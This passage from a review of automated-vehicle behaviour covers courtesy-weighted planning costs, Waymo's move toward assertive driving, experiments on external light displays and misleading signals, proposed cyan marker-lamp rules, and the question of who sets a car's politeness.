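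Their solution is to add a cost for the inconvenience that the AV causes to the other driver:

*C* = *S* + *λ* × max(0, *H* − *H*₀)

Here, *C* is the total cost of a plan and *S* is the cost to the AV itself. *H* is the other driver's cost if the AV follows the plan and that driver responds as well as they can. *H*₀ is that driver's cost in a baseline situation, such as one without the AV. The weight *λ* (lambda) sets how much the other driver's inconvenience counts, and when it is zero, only the AV's own cost counts.

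The "max" means that the AV is penalized for making the driver worse off than in the baseline, but not rewarded for making them better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with evidence that people mind losses more than they value equal gains. If the formula didn't subtract the baseline, the AV would also be penalized for delays it hadn't caused, which could make it too cautious.

Suppose an AV wants to move into a lane where a human is driving. The costs below are invented, and the three columns on the right show each plan's total cost for different values of *λ*.

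| Plan | Cost to the AV | Inconvenience to the driver | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 1 | *λ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge ahead with a small gap | 2 | 6 | **2** | 8 | 14 |
| Merge ahead with a large gap | 4 | 2 | 4 | **6** | 8 |
| Merge behind | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | **7** |

The selfish AV cuts in and makes the driver brake. With a courtesy weight of 1, it leaves more room, and with a weight of 2, it merges behind the driver. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. As they raised the weight, the AV left a larger gap, until the driver could keep a constant speed. When both cars started slightly faster, a selfish AV still sped up and cut in, but a courteous one slowed down and merged behind. In another simulation, a selfish AV turned left across the path of an oncoming driver, who had to brake, while a courteous one waited in the middle of the junction.

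The choice of baseline can matter as much as the weight, because engineers who choose a baseline are in effect deciding who is entitled to go first. In one of the paper's examples, a human driver wants to turn right while an AV approaches from the left, going straight on. If the baseline is a road without the AV, the driver would have turned immediately, so the AV would inconvenience them by going first, and a courteous AV slows down. It also slows down if the baseline is an AV that does everything it can to help. But if the baseline is an AV that keeps its current speed, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the AV adds no inconvenience by going first, and even a courteous AV does so.

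Real drivers seem to take some account of each other's inconvenience. When Sun and colleagues added the courtesy term to a model of human driving, its predictions matched recordings of real traffic more closely. They suggest that engineers could make AVs more courteous than people, especially when the AV has no passengers to delay.

However, the method assumes that the other driver only responds to the AV and never tries to influence it, and that the driver's costs are known. A driver who edges forward to make the AV back down breaks the first assumption, and a high weight on courtesy would make this tactic more effective. Empty AVs would therefore be the easiest to exploit if they were the most courteous.

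### Waymo's more assertive robotaxis

Waymo once presented courtesy as one of its cars' advantages. Its *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) argued that a cyclist can't tell whether a human driver will yield or cut them off, and that Waymo's cars would remove much of this uncertainty because they all behaved in the same "safe, courteous, reliable" way.

Waymo's robotaxis weren't always courteous to pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) describes how Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist in San Francisco, recorded more than a dozen occasions when they drove past as he tried to use a marked crossing. But they had a reputation for giving way to other cars. In a KRWG interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley said that if you and a Waymo reached a four-way stop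 at the same time, it would always let you go first.

By mid-2025, people had noticed robotaxis starting to roll forward at crossings when a pedestrian had nearly reached the other side, according to SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025), which summarises a San Francisco Chronicle report. Waymo's David Margines confirmed that engineers had been testing such behaviour to get passengers to their destinations faster. He said being assertive makes a driver "more predictable", because they do what others expect of a human.

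Waymo has therefore used predictability to defend both courtesy and assertiveness. In 2021, predictability meant that every Waymo would behave like every other Waymo, and in 2025, that a Waymo would behave like a human driver. Both are reasonable aims, but a software update can change how the cars behave without changing how they look. Someone who has learned that Waymos always stop may keep relying on that after it stops being true.

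*Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, December 2025) reported that Waymo was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company needed this to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that cars which are too passive disrupt traffic. He gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. A human driver would cross the double yellow line to get round it, even though the rules forbid this, and Waymos now do the same.

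Some of what Bindley and others saw is ordinary human driving. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off with the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, much like the "piggybacking" that Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin filmed. The same car then changed lanes without signalling, which is harder to defend, as is the illegal U-turn for which police in San Bruno stopped another Waymo. One resident had heard of a Waymo rolling through a stop sign, but Waymo says its cars are designed to stop completely.

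These reports describe how Waymos treat people, not whether people now give way to Waymos more often. Bindley said that a Waymo that reaches a four-way stop first is now more likely to go, so other drivers probably get fewer chances to go ahead of it. People may therefore take advantage of the cars less often without having become more considerate. Waymo's updates could provide a good test because they change how the cars drive but not how they look. Researchers could compare how often people let Waymos merge at the same places and times of day, before and after an update.

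### Smoother traffic, risk and resentment

It is plausible that assertive AVs make traffic smoother, but the evidence is thin. Hesitant AVs confused drivers in the New York experiment, and residents and researchers have described them holding up traffic on real streets. One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos into central San Francisco, after getting stuck behind a double-parked car for several minutes, but now takes them there without any problem. None of this shows how much time assertive AVs save other drivers.

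Wilkins argues in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that the change erodes the company's claim to be safer than human drivers. Waymo's injury figures don't support this so far. Waymo (2026) reported in September that its cars had cut injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians by 93% and cyclists by 86%, over about 270 million miles.

An average over several years could hide a recent decline in safety. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), engineering professor Phil Koopman says companies should "reset the odometer" on their safety records after major software updates. The published totals allow a rough version of this. Zipper put Waymo's mileage at 127 million in January 2026, so more than half of the 270 million miles came later.

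The assumption least favourable to the newer software is that the first 127 million miles involved no injuries to pedestrians or cyclists. Even then, Waymo's overall figures imply that the later miles had about 87% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 74% fewer with cyclists. This assumes that the comparison with human drivers stayed the same as Waymo expanded to new places. The assertive cars could be more dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists than the polite ones were, but they are very unlikely to be as dangerous as human drivers.

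Injury figures don't include near misses, though. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. California also banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways in November 2026 after a series of incidents, according to Hogan. The cause may have been poor understanding of unusual situations rather than assertiveness.

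They also don't include the people whom an assertive AV startles or annoys. One pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it. He was "taken off guard" and preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly. Another resident disliked being stuck behind a Waymo that came to a complete stop on an empty street. She grew up in the city and rolls through such stops herself, but she didn't entirely trust the car to judge when that would be safe.

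## Do labels and signals change who goes first?

People judge whether they can go first mainly from how the AV moves. Its external lights can also sway them, even when the lights are wrong. Most experiments test signals that the AV will let someone through, so they don't show whether people give way to AVs. Only a few have tested whether a signal can get a driver to wait. Labelling a car as automated without changing how it drives usually makes little difference.

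### Stopping, creeping and braking early

For *Pedestrian interactions with automated vehicles*, Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 38 people cross a virtual street at a crossroads by walking around a room in Leeds with the scene displayed around them. An AV approached at 25 mph and always stopped at the junction. When it yielded, it then crept forward for four seconds and stopped again just short of the crossing point, driving on if the participant hadn't moved after three seconds. When it didn't yield, it pulled away from the junction immediately.

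Participants crossed before the AV in 77% of trials when it yielded and 26% when it didn't. The yielding AV also gave them at least seven more seconds to cross, so the difference wasn't only due to how they read its movements.

The next biggest influence was whether there was a zebra crossing. The table shows the average time from the start of the trial until participants stepped out, in trials where the AV yielded.

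| | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing | 6.1 seconds | 8.9 seconds |
| Pulsing light on the AV | 7.2 seconds | 7.8 seconds |

The light was a cyan band around the windscreen, which pulsed slowly from the moment the AV began to creep forward. Where there was no zebra crossing, it led significantly more participants to set off while the AV was still moving. It made no significant difference at a zebra crossing, because pedestrians there already have a good reason to expect the AV to stop.

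Madigan and colleagues didn't explain the light to participants. Of the 31 they interviewed afterwards, nine thought it meant the AV was going to stop, ten thought it meant they should go, and ten were completely unsure (some gave more than one answer). Only six mentioned the light when asked what information they had used, while 18 mentioned the AV's speed.

Braking is ambiguous when a car has a reason to slow down other than yielding. When the AV didn't yield, 33% of crossings at the zebra began while the AV was still slowing for the junction, compared with 11% where there was no zebra. Some of these participants may have thought the AV was braking for them rather than for the stop line.

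An AV can show its intention sooner by braking sooner, but early braking is harder to notice. *Using an automated vehicle's lateral deviation to communicate vehicle intent* (Sripada, 2020) reviews several experiments on this. In one by Schmidt and colleagues (2019), most pedestrians could tell that a car was braking when it was close and travelling at 15 km/h, but not when it was further away and travelling at 40 km/h. Yet observations of real traffic suggest that people feel comfortable crossing when drivers brake early, slow down a lot and stop well short of the crossing.

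Braking hard as well as early may avoid this problem. Dietrich and colleagues (2019) found that pedestrians started to cross sooner when an AV braked this way. They also tried making the front of the car dip more than it naturally would, but this had little effect and participants disliked it.

An AV's stopping distance can also affect how safe pedestrians feel. In *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (not the 2018 Delft paper of the same title), Bellet, Laurent and colleagues (2022) used virtual reality to show 40 people eight ways an AV could stop for a pedestrian. The participants were split equally between a group with an average age in the twenties and one with an average age in the sixties. Both groups felt safer when the AV stopped five metres away rather than two.

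Bellet and colleagues also tested a display that projected a zebra crossing onto the road, amber while the AV was braking and green once it had stopped. With the display, older people's safety ratings moved much closer to younger people's. But everyone rated the AV without the display first, so practice may explain some of the change.

### Moving sideways in the lane

Sripada tested whether an AV could show its intention by moving to one side of its lane. The analysis covered 638 people, who watched online videos of an AV approaching at 40 km/h and held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. The AV moved sideways by 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres, starting 50 or 30 metres away. For some participants, it moved towards them when it was going to yield and away from them when it wasn't. For others, the directions were reversed. Only some participants knew about the sideways movement in advance.

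In all four groups, participants were more willing to cross when the AV moved sideways to show that it was yielding. Pedestrians can apparently learn either code, which also suggests that neither is obvious. Each participant watched 28 videos, so they had practice that someone meeting an AV for the first time wouldn't have. Moving away from a pedestrian to signal yielding also conflicts with what drivers already do. When Fuest and colleagues (2018) asked drivers to show a pedestrian that they weren't going to stop, the drivers moved about half a metre away from the pedestrian.

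Moving sideways is a much clearer signal at a narrow passage, because moving aside makes room for the other driver. Li and colleagues compared cars labelled as automated and human-driven in a simulated bottleneck. Some of the yielding cars braked and also moved a metre away from the participant. Drivers rated these cars as safer, easier to understand and more trustworthy than cars that only braked. Cars that weren't going to yield were also easier to understand when they moved towards the middle of the road.

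Li and colleagues' light band made drivers feel safer and trust a yielding AV more, but it made the AV's behaviour easier to understand only when the AV hadn't moved aside. When a movement is clear enough, a light seems to add reassurance but little information. These findings come from drivers' ratings and don't show whether drivers went first more often.

### When the light is wrong

A display could be wrong because of a fault, or because the AV changes its plan after the light comes on. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022) tested how people judge an AV whose light shows that it is yielding when it isn't.

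In the study, 149 people watched online videos of an AV approaching at 30 km/h on a street shared by pedestrians and vehicles, with no signs indicating who goes first. The AV braked almost to a stop in half of the videos and kept going at 30 km/h in the other half. Every video ended when the AV was 11 metres away, and participants rated their willingness to cross in front of it from 1 ("very low") to 7 ("very high").

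The AV had no light, a steady light to show that it was driving itself, or a light that began to pulse when the AV was 25 metres away to show that it was yielding. Lau and colleagues explained these meanings to participants beforehand. The table gives the average ratings for the smaller of the two AVs tested, modelled on a small electric car.

| AV's movement | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
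|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Not yielding | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |

When the AV yielded, the pulsing light raised willingness to cross from 3.96 to 5.75, an increase of 1.79 points. When it didn't yield, the light raised willingness from 1.89 to 3.55, an increase of 1.66 points. The false signal therefore had almost as much effect as the true one. For the larger AV, modelled on a bus, the increases were 1.89 points when it yielded and 1.88 when it didn't.

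Participants did pay attention to the AV's movement. When it yielded, their willingness to cross rose by 2.07 points without a light and by 2.20 points with the pulsing light. But they seem to have added the two cues together instead of using the movement to check the light. As a result, they were nearly as willing to cross in front of an AV that had a pulsing light but wasn't slowing down (3.55) as in front of one that had no light and had almost stopped (3.96).

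This could be fatal on a real street. An AV travelling at 30 km/h covers 11 metres in 1.3 seconds, so anyone who trusted the light and stepped out would still be in its path when it arrived, unless it braked hard.

The experiment can't show how many people would step out. An average of 3.55 is below the middle of the scale, and the answers varied widely. When the light was wrong, participants who had found it more helpful tended to be more willing to cross the smaller AV's path (a correlation of 0.81), so the average probably combines people who relied on the light with people who ignored it. Participants were also in no danger, and the videos ended before the AV drove on, so they never learned that the light could be wrong.

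Other experiments have found different responses when light and movement conflict. Lau and colleagues cite one by Kaleefathullah and colleagues in which pedestrians crossed when the display was on, even though the AV showed no sign of braking. They also cite one by Dey and colleagues, using a real car, in which pedestrians mostly went by the car's movement. People may rely more on a light after it has been right many times, or be more careful around a real car.

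Sripada describes experiments by De Clercq and colleagues (2019) and Eisma and colleagues (2020) in which pedestrians were willing to cross as soon as a display showed that the AV would yield, even though it hadn't begun to brake. Displays save time this way, but a mistake would also be hardest to spot at this point because pedestrians can't yet check the display against the vehicle's braking.

### Displays on busier streets

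Most display experiments involve one pedestrian and one AV, but two trials from 2026 included other traffic. They reached quite different conclusions.

In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a four-lane street in virtual reality while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Some AVs had no display. Others showed either what the vehicle was doing ("Braking" or "Driving") or an instruction to the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"). The displays distracted participants and sometimes misled them, mainly when an AV in another lane signalled that it was yielding. A pedestrian could see that signal and overlook the AV that was about to cross their path.

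Instructions misled people more often than descriptions of the vehicle, probably because "Walk" sounds like advice about the whole road. According to *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of how AVs explain themselves, researchers already avoid messages such as "Cross" because a vehicle in the next lane may not stop. But participants spent longer looking at descriptions and found them more mentally demanding. An abstract light may not solve the problem either, since ten of the people interviewed in Leeds took the cyan band as an instruction to go.

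All 45 of Ye and colleagues' participants were between 20 and 28, and 35 of them worked or did research in transport. Older people and children might find several displays even harder to follow.

In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) found clearer benefits. Forty people took part in virtual reality as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver, using a real bicycle to cycle and a steering wheel and pedals to drive. The AV had a cyan light band on all four sides, which pulsed when the vehicle was going to yield. Participants didn't know in advance what the light meant.

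With the light, participants felt safer (1.62 versus 0.64 on a scale from −3 to 3), trusted the AV more (3.72 versus 2.97 out of 5) and found the encounters less mentally demanding. But the light's effect on their behaviour depended on how they were travelling.

| Participant's role | Time before entering the road or junction without the light | With the light |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | 15.05 seconds | 13.79 seconds |
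| Cyclist | 18.84 seconds | 20.24 seconds |
| Pedestrian | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Drivers may have benefited most because they faced a deadlock like the one Strelau and Deml studied, and the light showed them that the AV was going to break it.

The cyclists were riding straight on, and the AVs had to give way to them before turning right. The light gave the cyclists a reason to feel safer, but they reached the junction later. They also looked at the AVs more in two of the three traffic conditions, so they may have slowed down to work out what the light meant.

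Colley and colleagues conclude that a single design can work for all three groups, though their participants' ratings support this better than the participants' behaviour does. The AV that participants had to deal with always yielded, so nobody could be misled by trusting the light. This probably explains much of the difference from the results of Ye and colleagues, whose experiment included some AVs that didn't yield.

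### Asking drivers to wait

An AV could also display a request to be let through. Sahin Ippoliti and colleagues tested this in their online video survey of 90 people. Some AVs in the videos had displays that imitated drivers' informal signals and were meant to make people sympathize with the AV.

The displays made participants feel more sympathy and encouraged them to give way. They worked better when they showed that the AV was on an urgent journey or had been waiting a long time. Both messages give drivers a reason to help this particular vehicle, and someone who has already waited also seems to deserve a turn. One driver in a test-track study similarly suggested that an AV could show that it was carrying a pregnant woman or someone who was late.

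This is the most direct evidence that a signal can make drivers more courteous to an AV, but the participants only said they would wait and weren't actually delayed. The message might also become less effective over time, which the videos couldn't test. A robotaxi company would have an incentive to show on every trip that its passengers were in a hurry, and drivers who saw the message every day would soon have little reason to believe it.

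The test-track study by Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues also recorded who went first. Participants drove their own cars towards a gap between two parked cars while the apparent AV, which had a hidden driver, approached from the other side at about 10–12 km/h. A display on the AV's grille showed two white bars moving together to signal slowing down, or one white bar spreading outwards to signal speeding up. Sometimes the display was off. Participants had learned the signals beforehand.

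| AV's display | Participant went first | Participant waited |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | 64 of 72 trials (89%) | 8 (11%) |
| Off | 32 of 72 (44%) | 40 (56%) |
| Speeding up | 19 of 72 (26%) | 53 (74%) |

Participants waited for the AV more often when its display showed that it was speeding up. Unlike drivers who met the unyielding AV in the New York experiment, they usually had a choice, because the hidden driver left them enough time and space to go first. But the hidden driver's style always matched the display, so the table shows their combined effect, and the display could account for anything from very little to most of it.

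Participants said they used both the display and the AV's driving to decide whether to go first. When the display showed that the AV was speeding up, about half of the reasons they gave for waiting were about the display. When the display was off, they judged by the AV's speed, distance and position in the road. They expected the AV to go first if it was in the middle and to wait if it kept to the right. A few assumed that an AV with its display off would drive defensively, so they went first.

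Some participants pushed ahead even when the AV signalled that it was speeding up, and about a third of the reasons they gave were about testing what it could do. Two participants insisted on going first after the AV had already entered the gap, and the hidden driver had to reverse. Clearly displaying what the AV is about to do won't stop people who want to see whether it will yield.

Some participants may also have trusted the display too much. In five trials, participants felt that the AV was going too fast for a car that was supposedly slowing down, but they believed the display and went first anyway. At 10 km/h, a collision would probably have caused only a dented bumper.

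Simulator studies consistently show that displays can help at narrow passages. Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues cite earlier work in which displays reduced crashes and the time drivers took to get through. In one of these studies, Rettenmaier and Bengler (2021) concluded that an AV should combine a display with a sideways movement.

### Marking a car as automated

A label shows people that a car is driving itself, but not what it will do next. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of research on displays, reports that Singapore already requires AVs to carry distinctive lighting to identify them as automated.

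The steady light in Lau and colleagues' experiment was a label of this kind. It raised willingness to cross by only 0.21 points when the smaller AV yielded and 0.33 when it didn't. But this is a weak test, because participants already knew every vehicle in the videos was an AV.

*Please let me merge* (Ehrhardt, 2025) is more informative because it compared cars that behaved identically, with and without a display marking them as automated. Ehrhardt studied motorway slip roads, where drivers joining the motorway have to negotiate with those already on it. She first showed people videos online, then ran a driving-simulator experiment in Germany and repeated it in the UK.

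The label usually made no difference to how participants drove, though in one situation they kept a greater distance from the car marked as automated. They rated its behaviour as highly as the unmarked car's, or higher. Whether or not the car was automated, they preferred it to change lanes slowly in the middle of the slip road, and they liked the other driver to slow down for them.

These results fit Li and colleagues' finding that calling a car automated didn't change how drivers rated it. They fit less well with Soni and colleagues' Dutch field experiment, in which men indicated smaller gaps in front of a car with a "Self-driving" sticker. The tasks may partly explain the difference. Soni and colleagues asked participants how close they would let the car come before pulling out, which depends heavily on whether they trust it to brake. A driver who guesses wrong on a slip road at motorway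 speed risks much more serious harm.

People might treat AVs differently only when they can recognise them. Mohammad and colleagues' comparison of studies that did and didn't announce the AV fits this idea. But those studies also differed in their roads, vehicles and instructions, so the comparison can't show that recognition was the cause.

A better test would be to drive the same AV along the same streets, show its label on randomly chosen days, and ask people who encountered it whether they had noticed it was an AV. If only those who noticed behaved differently, recognition would be the likely reason. However, people who notice an AV may also be more interested in the technology or more cautious.

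### Do AVs need displays?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether AVs need displays to replace the gestures and eye contact of human drivers. Some think they do, while others think a vehicle's movement is enough in all but a few situations. *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020) contrasts two studies. In one, the researchers thought that pedestrians would mostly stick to their existing habits. In the other, by Habibovic and colleagues, people felt calmer, safer and more in control when an AV had a display.

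The best argument against displays is that people seldom use explicit signals now, so an AV that can't gesture lacks little that human drivers use. Lee and colleagues saw about 4% of drivers make a hand gesture. Sripada cites a field study by Dey and colleagues (2017) of a crossing where 96% of pedestrians made no explicit gesture to drivers and no driver gestured to a pedestrian.

Rare signals can still matter, because the few encounters with a gesture may be the ones that would otherwise have gone wrong. If an AV met 500 people a day and 4% of those encounters needed a signal (invented figures), it would need to signal 20 times a day. Pedestrians may also get information from drivers who don't gesture. In a 2017 study by Sucha and colleagues, also cited by Sripada, 84% of pedestrians tried to make eye contact with the driver when crossing.

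That people like displays is weaker evidence that they need them. In a field study by Clamann and colleagues, summarised by Lau and colleagues, a display had no effect on pedestrians' willingness to cross, but participants said it was useful. In Colley and colleagues' study, pedestrians also felt safer with the light but did not step out any sooner. Feeling safer may be valuable in itself, especially for people who would otherwise avoid AVs, but only if the AV is going to stop.

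Road design may do more than a display on the car. Bonneviot, Coeugnet and Brangier (2023), in *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles*, asked 731 people online about three ways of communicating with pedestrians: light bands on the AV, an animated driver in a cap who appeared on the windscreen and spoke, and a row of roadside poles that tracked vehicles and pedestrians and had traffic lights for both.

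The light bands, the animated driver and the roadside poles all made people more willing to cross and more trusting of AVs. The poles did best and the light bands did worst. This is hardly a practical comparison, because participants were imagining how they would feel after watching short narrated videos, and the poles would have to stand every five metres along the road. But the result agrees with the Leeds experiment, where a painted zebra crossing saved nearly three seconds and the light on the AV saved about half a second.

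*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that researchers should ask when displays on AVs help, whom they help and which designs work, rather than whether AVs need them in general. The results support this. The light made no significant difference at the Leeds zebra crossing, but a similar one helped drivers resolve a deadlock in Colley and colleagues' experiment. It also seems to have slowed cyclists who had the right of way.

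The harm from a wrong signal is much harder to estimate than the benefit of a right one. The light was never wrong in Leeds or in Colley and colleagues' experiment, while the pulsing light in Lau and colleagues' videos was wrong half of the time. A display on a real AV would presumably be wrong very rarely, after thousands of correct signals, and by then many pedestrians might have stopped checking whether the car was slowing down.

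## How should automated vehicles signal intent, and how polite should they be?

AVs should show what they are about to do mainly by how they move, and use lights to confirm it. They should take their turn when they have priority, because giving way to everyone confuses people and delays the traffic behind. The evidence is stronger on signalling than on politeness. Experiments alone can't settle how much of a passenger's time an AV should give up for strangers, because that is partly a moral question.

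### Movement first

An AV signals that it will give way more reliably by braking than by showing a light, because once it has slowed to 5 km/h it can stop in less than a metre, even if its software then changes its plan.

An AV that is giving way should brake early and firmly enough for people to notice, and stop well short of them. At a narrow passage, it should also move aside. When somebody makes room for it, it should set off promptly, because a long pause looks like an offer to wait.

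The main objection is that movement can be ambiguous, and people like to have it explained. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, surveyed 116 people in the United States and Canada about an automated golf cart carrying passengers through a shopping mall or airport at up to 15 km/h. When the cart crossed a pedestrian's path without slowing, participants rated it safer if it used lights and sound to show it was going first. They also felt safer when it signalled a turn with flashing lights, or by projecting its path, than when it turned without signalling.

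But participants saw sketches, which can't show how a vehicle speeds up or slows down, so movement probably seemed less informative than it would in real life.

The survey also suggests that moving sideways does not always work well as a signal. Participants felt much safer when the cart stopped or slowed for a pedestrian crossing its path than when it steered around the pedestrian without slowing. Moving aside may work at a narrow passage, but a pedestrian who sees a vehicle swerve has to guess which way to step.

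### Describing the vehicle or instructing people

A display should describe what the AV is doing and let other people decide how to respond. An AV can reliably report that it is braking, but it can't guarantee that the next lane is clear. For the same reason, the Highway Code tells human drivers not to wave pedestrians across.

Instructions do have advantages. Dutch cyclists were much less likely to give up their right of way when an AV showed the word "GO", and Ye and colleagues' participants found descriptions more mentally demanding than instructions. "Walk" would probably do no harm on a narrow street with no other traffic, but pedestrians who get used to obeying it there may also obey it on a four-lane road, where it could mislead them.

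The display should also come on only after the AV has started to brake, so that pedestrians can check the message against the vehicle's movement as soon as it appears. They may have to wait a second or so longer, but that seems acceptable.

### Should AVs carry a visible mark?

A light that marks a car as automated could let people know that the car may not understand a wave, or that the person in the driver's seat isn't watching the road. It would also help witnesses report problems and help researchers study how people treat AVs.

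The argument against marking AVs is that a mark could encourage people to take advantage of them. De Melo and colleagues argue that people sort humans and machines into "us" and "them" and cooperate less with "them", and a mark would make that sorting easier. However, labels have usually made little difference to how people drive around AVs, although most of the people tested had little or no experience of AVs. Many robotaxis are already easy to recognise, so leaving off the mark would mainly disguise privately owned AVs that look like ordinary cars.

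In October 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, proposed allowing cyan marker lamps on automated vehicles. The lamps would be optional, and a driverless car without them would still be legal, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*. A vehicle could have four to eight lamps, at least 15 inches (38 cm) above the ground, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026). They would shine steadily when the occupants aren't expected to monitor the road. The public had until 25 November to comment, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Revives Rules for Car Bulb Size Reporting*.

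A United Nations task force is drafting its own regulation on blue-green marker lamps. In November it was still discussing their brightness and viewing angles, according to papers listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations. One proposal would add folding reflective markers to trailers, so that people behind a trailer could also tell that an automated lorry was towing it. The agenda for the task force's 26 November meeting included a questionnaire survey from China.

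The cyan marker lamps would mean only that the car is driving itself, but Li, Madigan, Colley and their colleagues all used cyan light to show that an AV was giving way. If AVs use steady cyan for "automated" and pulsing cyan for "yielding", some people are likely to confuse the two, especially at a distance or in the rain. Designers need to solve this before the lamps become common. A different colour or position for the yielding signal would be safer, though researchers should test this with people who haven't been told what the lights mean.

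### Should owners choose how polite their car is?

Sikkenk and Terken found that courtesy varies between people and situations, and argued that this raises concerns about giving every AV the same standard behaviour. Someone who always lets others out of side roads might be embarrassed to sit in a car that never does. A parent taking a sick child to hospital has a good reason to want the car to be less courteous than usual.

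If owners could choose how courteous their cars were, they would gain from a rude setting at the expense of other road users. Suppose that refusing to let someone in saves the owner 3 seconds and delays the other person by 5 (invented figures). If everyone is on each side equally often, and everybody chooses the courteous setting, each person loses 3 seconds in one encounter but saves 5 in another, so they are all better off. But each owner would do better still by choosing the rude setting while others stay courteous, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. Other road users also couldn't see which setting a car was on, so two identical cars might treat them differently at the same junction.

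People may make this choice less selfishly than the dilemma suggests. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human cooperation when acting through autonomous machines*, found that participants programmed an AV to act more cooperatively than they did when driving themselves. The researchers argue that selfish short-term rewards stand out less when people decide in advance, so people think more about society's interests. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that groups also cooperated more when their members let artificial agents play for them in a game where the group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

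Neither result is direct evidence about giving way, because the driving experiments set self-interest, such as comfort, against collective interests, such as the environment. An owner choosing a politeness setting would be thinking of other drivers, some of whom they may find irritating. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch also found that past experience influenced how people programmed their vehicles, so owners might make their vehicles less courteous after seeing other drivers take advantage of that courtesy.

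If the effect does carry over to giving way, owners should set their car's politeness before a journey and be unable to lower it on the way. In Youssef and colleagues' survey, careful drivers were noticeably more courteous than others only when they weren't in a rush. A politeness button on the dashboard would let owners in a rush make their AV less courteous too.

Robotaxi passengers don't own the car, so the company decides how polite it is. The company has a commercial reason to prefer quick journeys and can change the behaviour of thousands of cars with one update. This makes a legal minimum for courtesy more important for robotaxis than for private cars. Private owners could reasonably have some choice above the same minimum, but that choice needs an upper limit too, because a car that always let others go first would hold up the drivers behind it.

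### Whose time counts?

Engineers can write the trade-off between a passenger's time and someone else's as a formula. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019) borrows one from social psychology:

*U* = *A* cos *φ* + *B* sin *φ*

Here, *U* is the value of a plan, *A* is the benefit to the AV and its passengers, and *B* is the benefit to the other driver. The angle *φ* (phi) sets how much each benefit counts. At 0° only *A* counts, at 45° both count equally, and at 90° only *B* counts. Sun and colleagues' courtesy term penalises an AV for making others worse off, whereas this formula also rewards it for making them better off.

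Suppose going first would save an AV's passenger 4 seconds and delay the other driver by 6 seconds. The value of going first is then 4 cos *φ* − 6 sin *φ*, which is positive only if *φ* is below about 34°. An AV set to 30° would go first, and one set to 45° would wait.

This leaves out anyone behind the AV. If an AV stops for a pedestrian who doesn't have priority, the stop might delay its passenger by 5 seconds and save the pedestrian 12. That looks worthwhile when the road behind is empty. But if three drivers behind, who had no say in the decision, also lose 5 seconds each, the total delay is 20 seconds.

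An AV that decided whether to yield by adding up everyone's delay would be unfair to pedestrians. Busy roads nearly always have a queue, so it would almost never stop for anyone on foot, and the delay to a bus with 40 passengers would outweigh the delay to almost any group at the kerb. A second of waiting is also worse in the rain than in a dry seat. Legal priority protects pedestrians from this calculation. An AV should respect that priority however many people are waiting behind the vehicle, and weigh delays only when the law leaves it a choice.

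Passengers may not mind giving up a little time. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) reports on focus groups in Bristol, where one participant said of being stuck behind a cyclist, "if I'm looking at my phone I don't care". Others thought this tolerance would run out, particularly on a country road where the car was doing 20 mph but could be doing 60.

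An AV that always yields may not earn much goodwill. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* examines the "machine penalty", people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with each other. People cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans when the agents acted fairly, but not when the agents were selfish or altruistic. These agents were chatbots playing games, so the result may not apply to cars. However, it fits the complaints about AVs that never take their turn, and it suggests that an AV should let others go when it is their turn and expect the same in return.

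### Adapting to place, weather and person

People would more easily learn how an AV behaves if it behaved the same way everywhere, but it would sometimes be wrong, because traffic laws differ between countries, as do informal rules such as "piggybacking" at American four-way stops. Adapting to local rules makes sense as long as all the AVs in one place behave alike, because most people meet AVs mainly where they live.

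An AV should brake earlier on wet or icy roads, since stopping distances are longer. There is also a case for stopping more readily for pedestrians when it rains, because they gain more from a shorter wait while the delay is no worse for the AV's passengers.

Adapting to the person is harder to justify, and whether it is justified depends on the reason. Someone who walks slowly needs a longer stop, whatever their age. In Golchoubian and colleagues' study, participants thought the cart was safer and more intelligent when it stopped completely for a child running about than when it steered around the child. These adjustments respond to what a person needs to cross safely.

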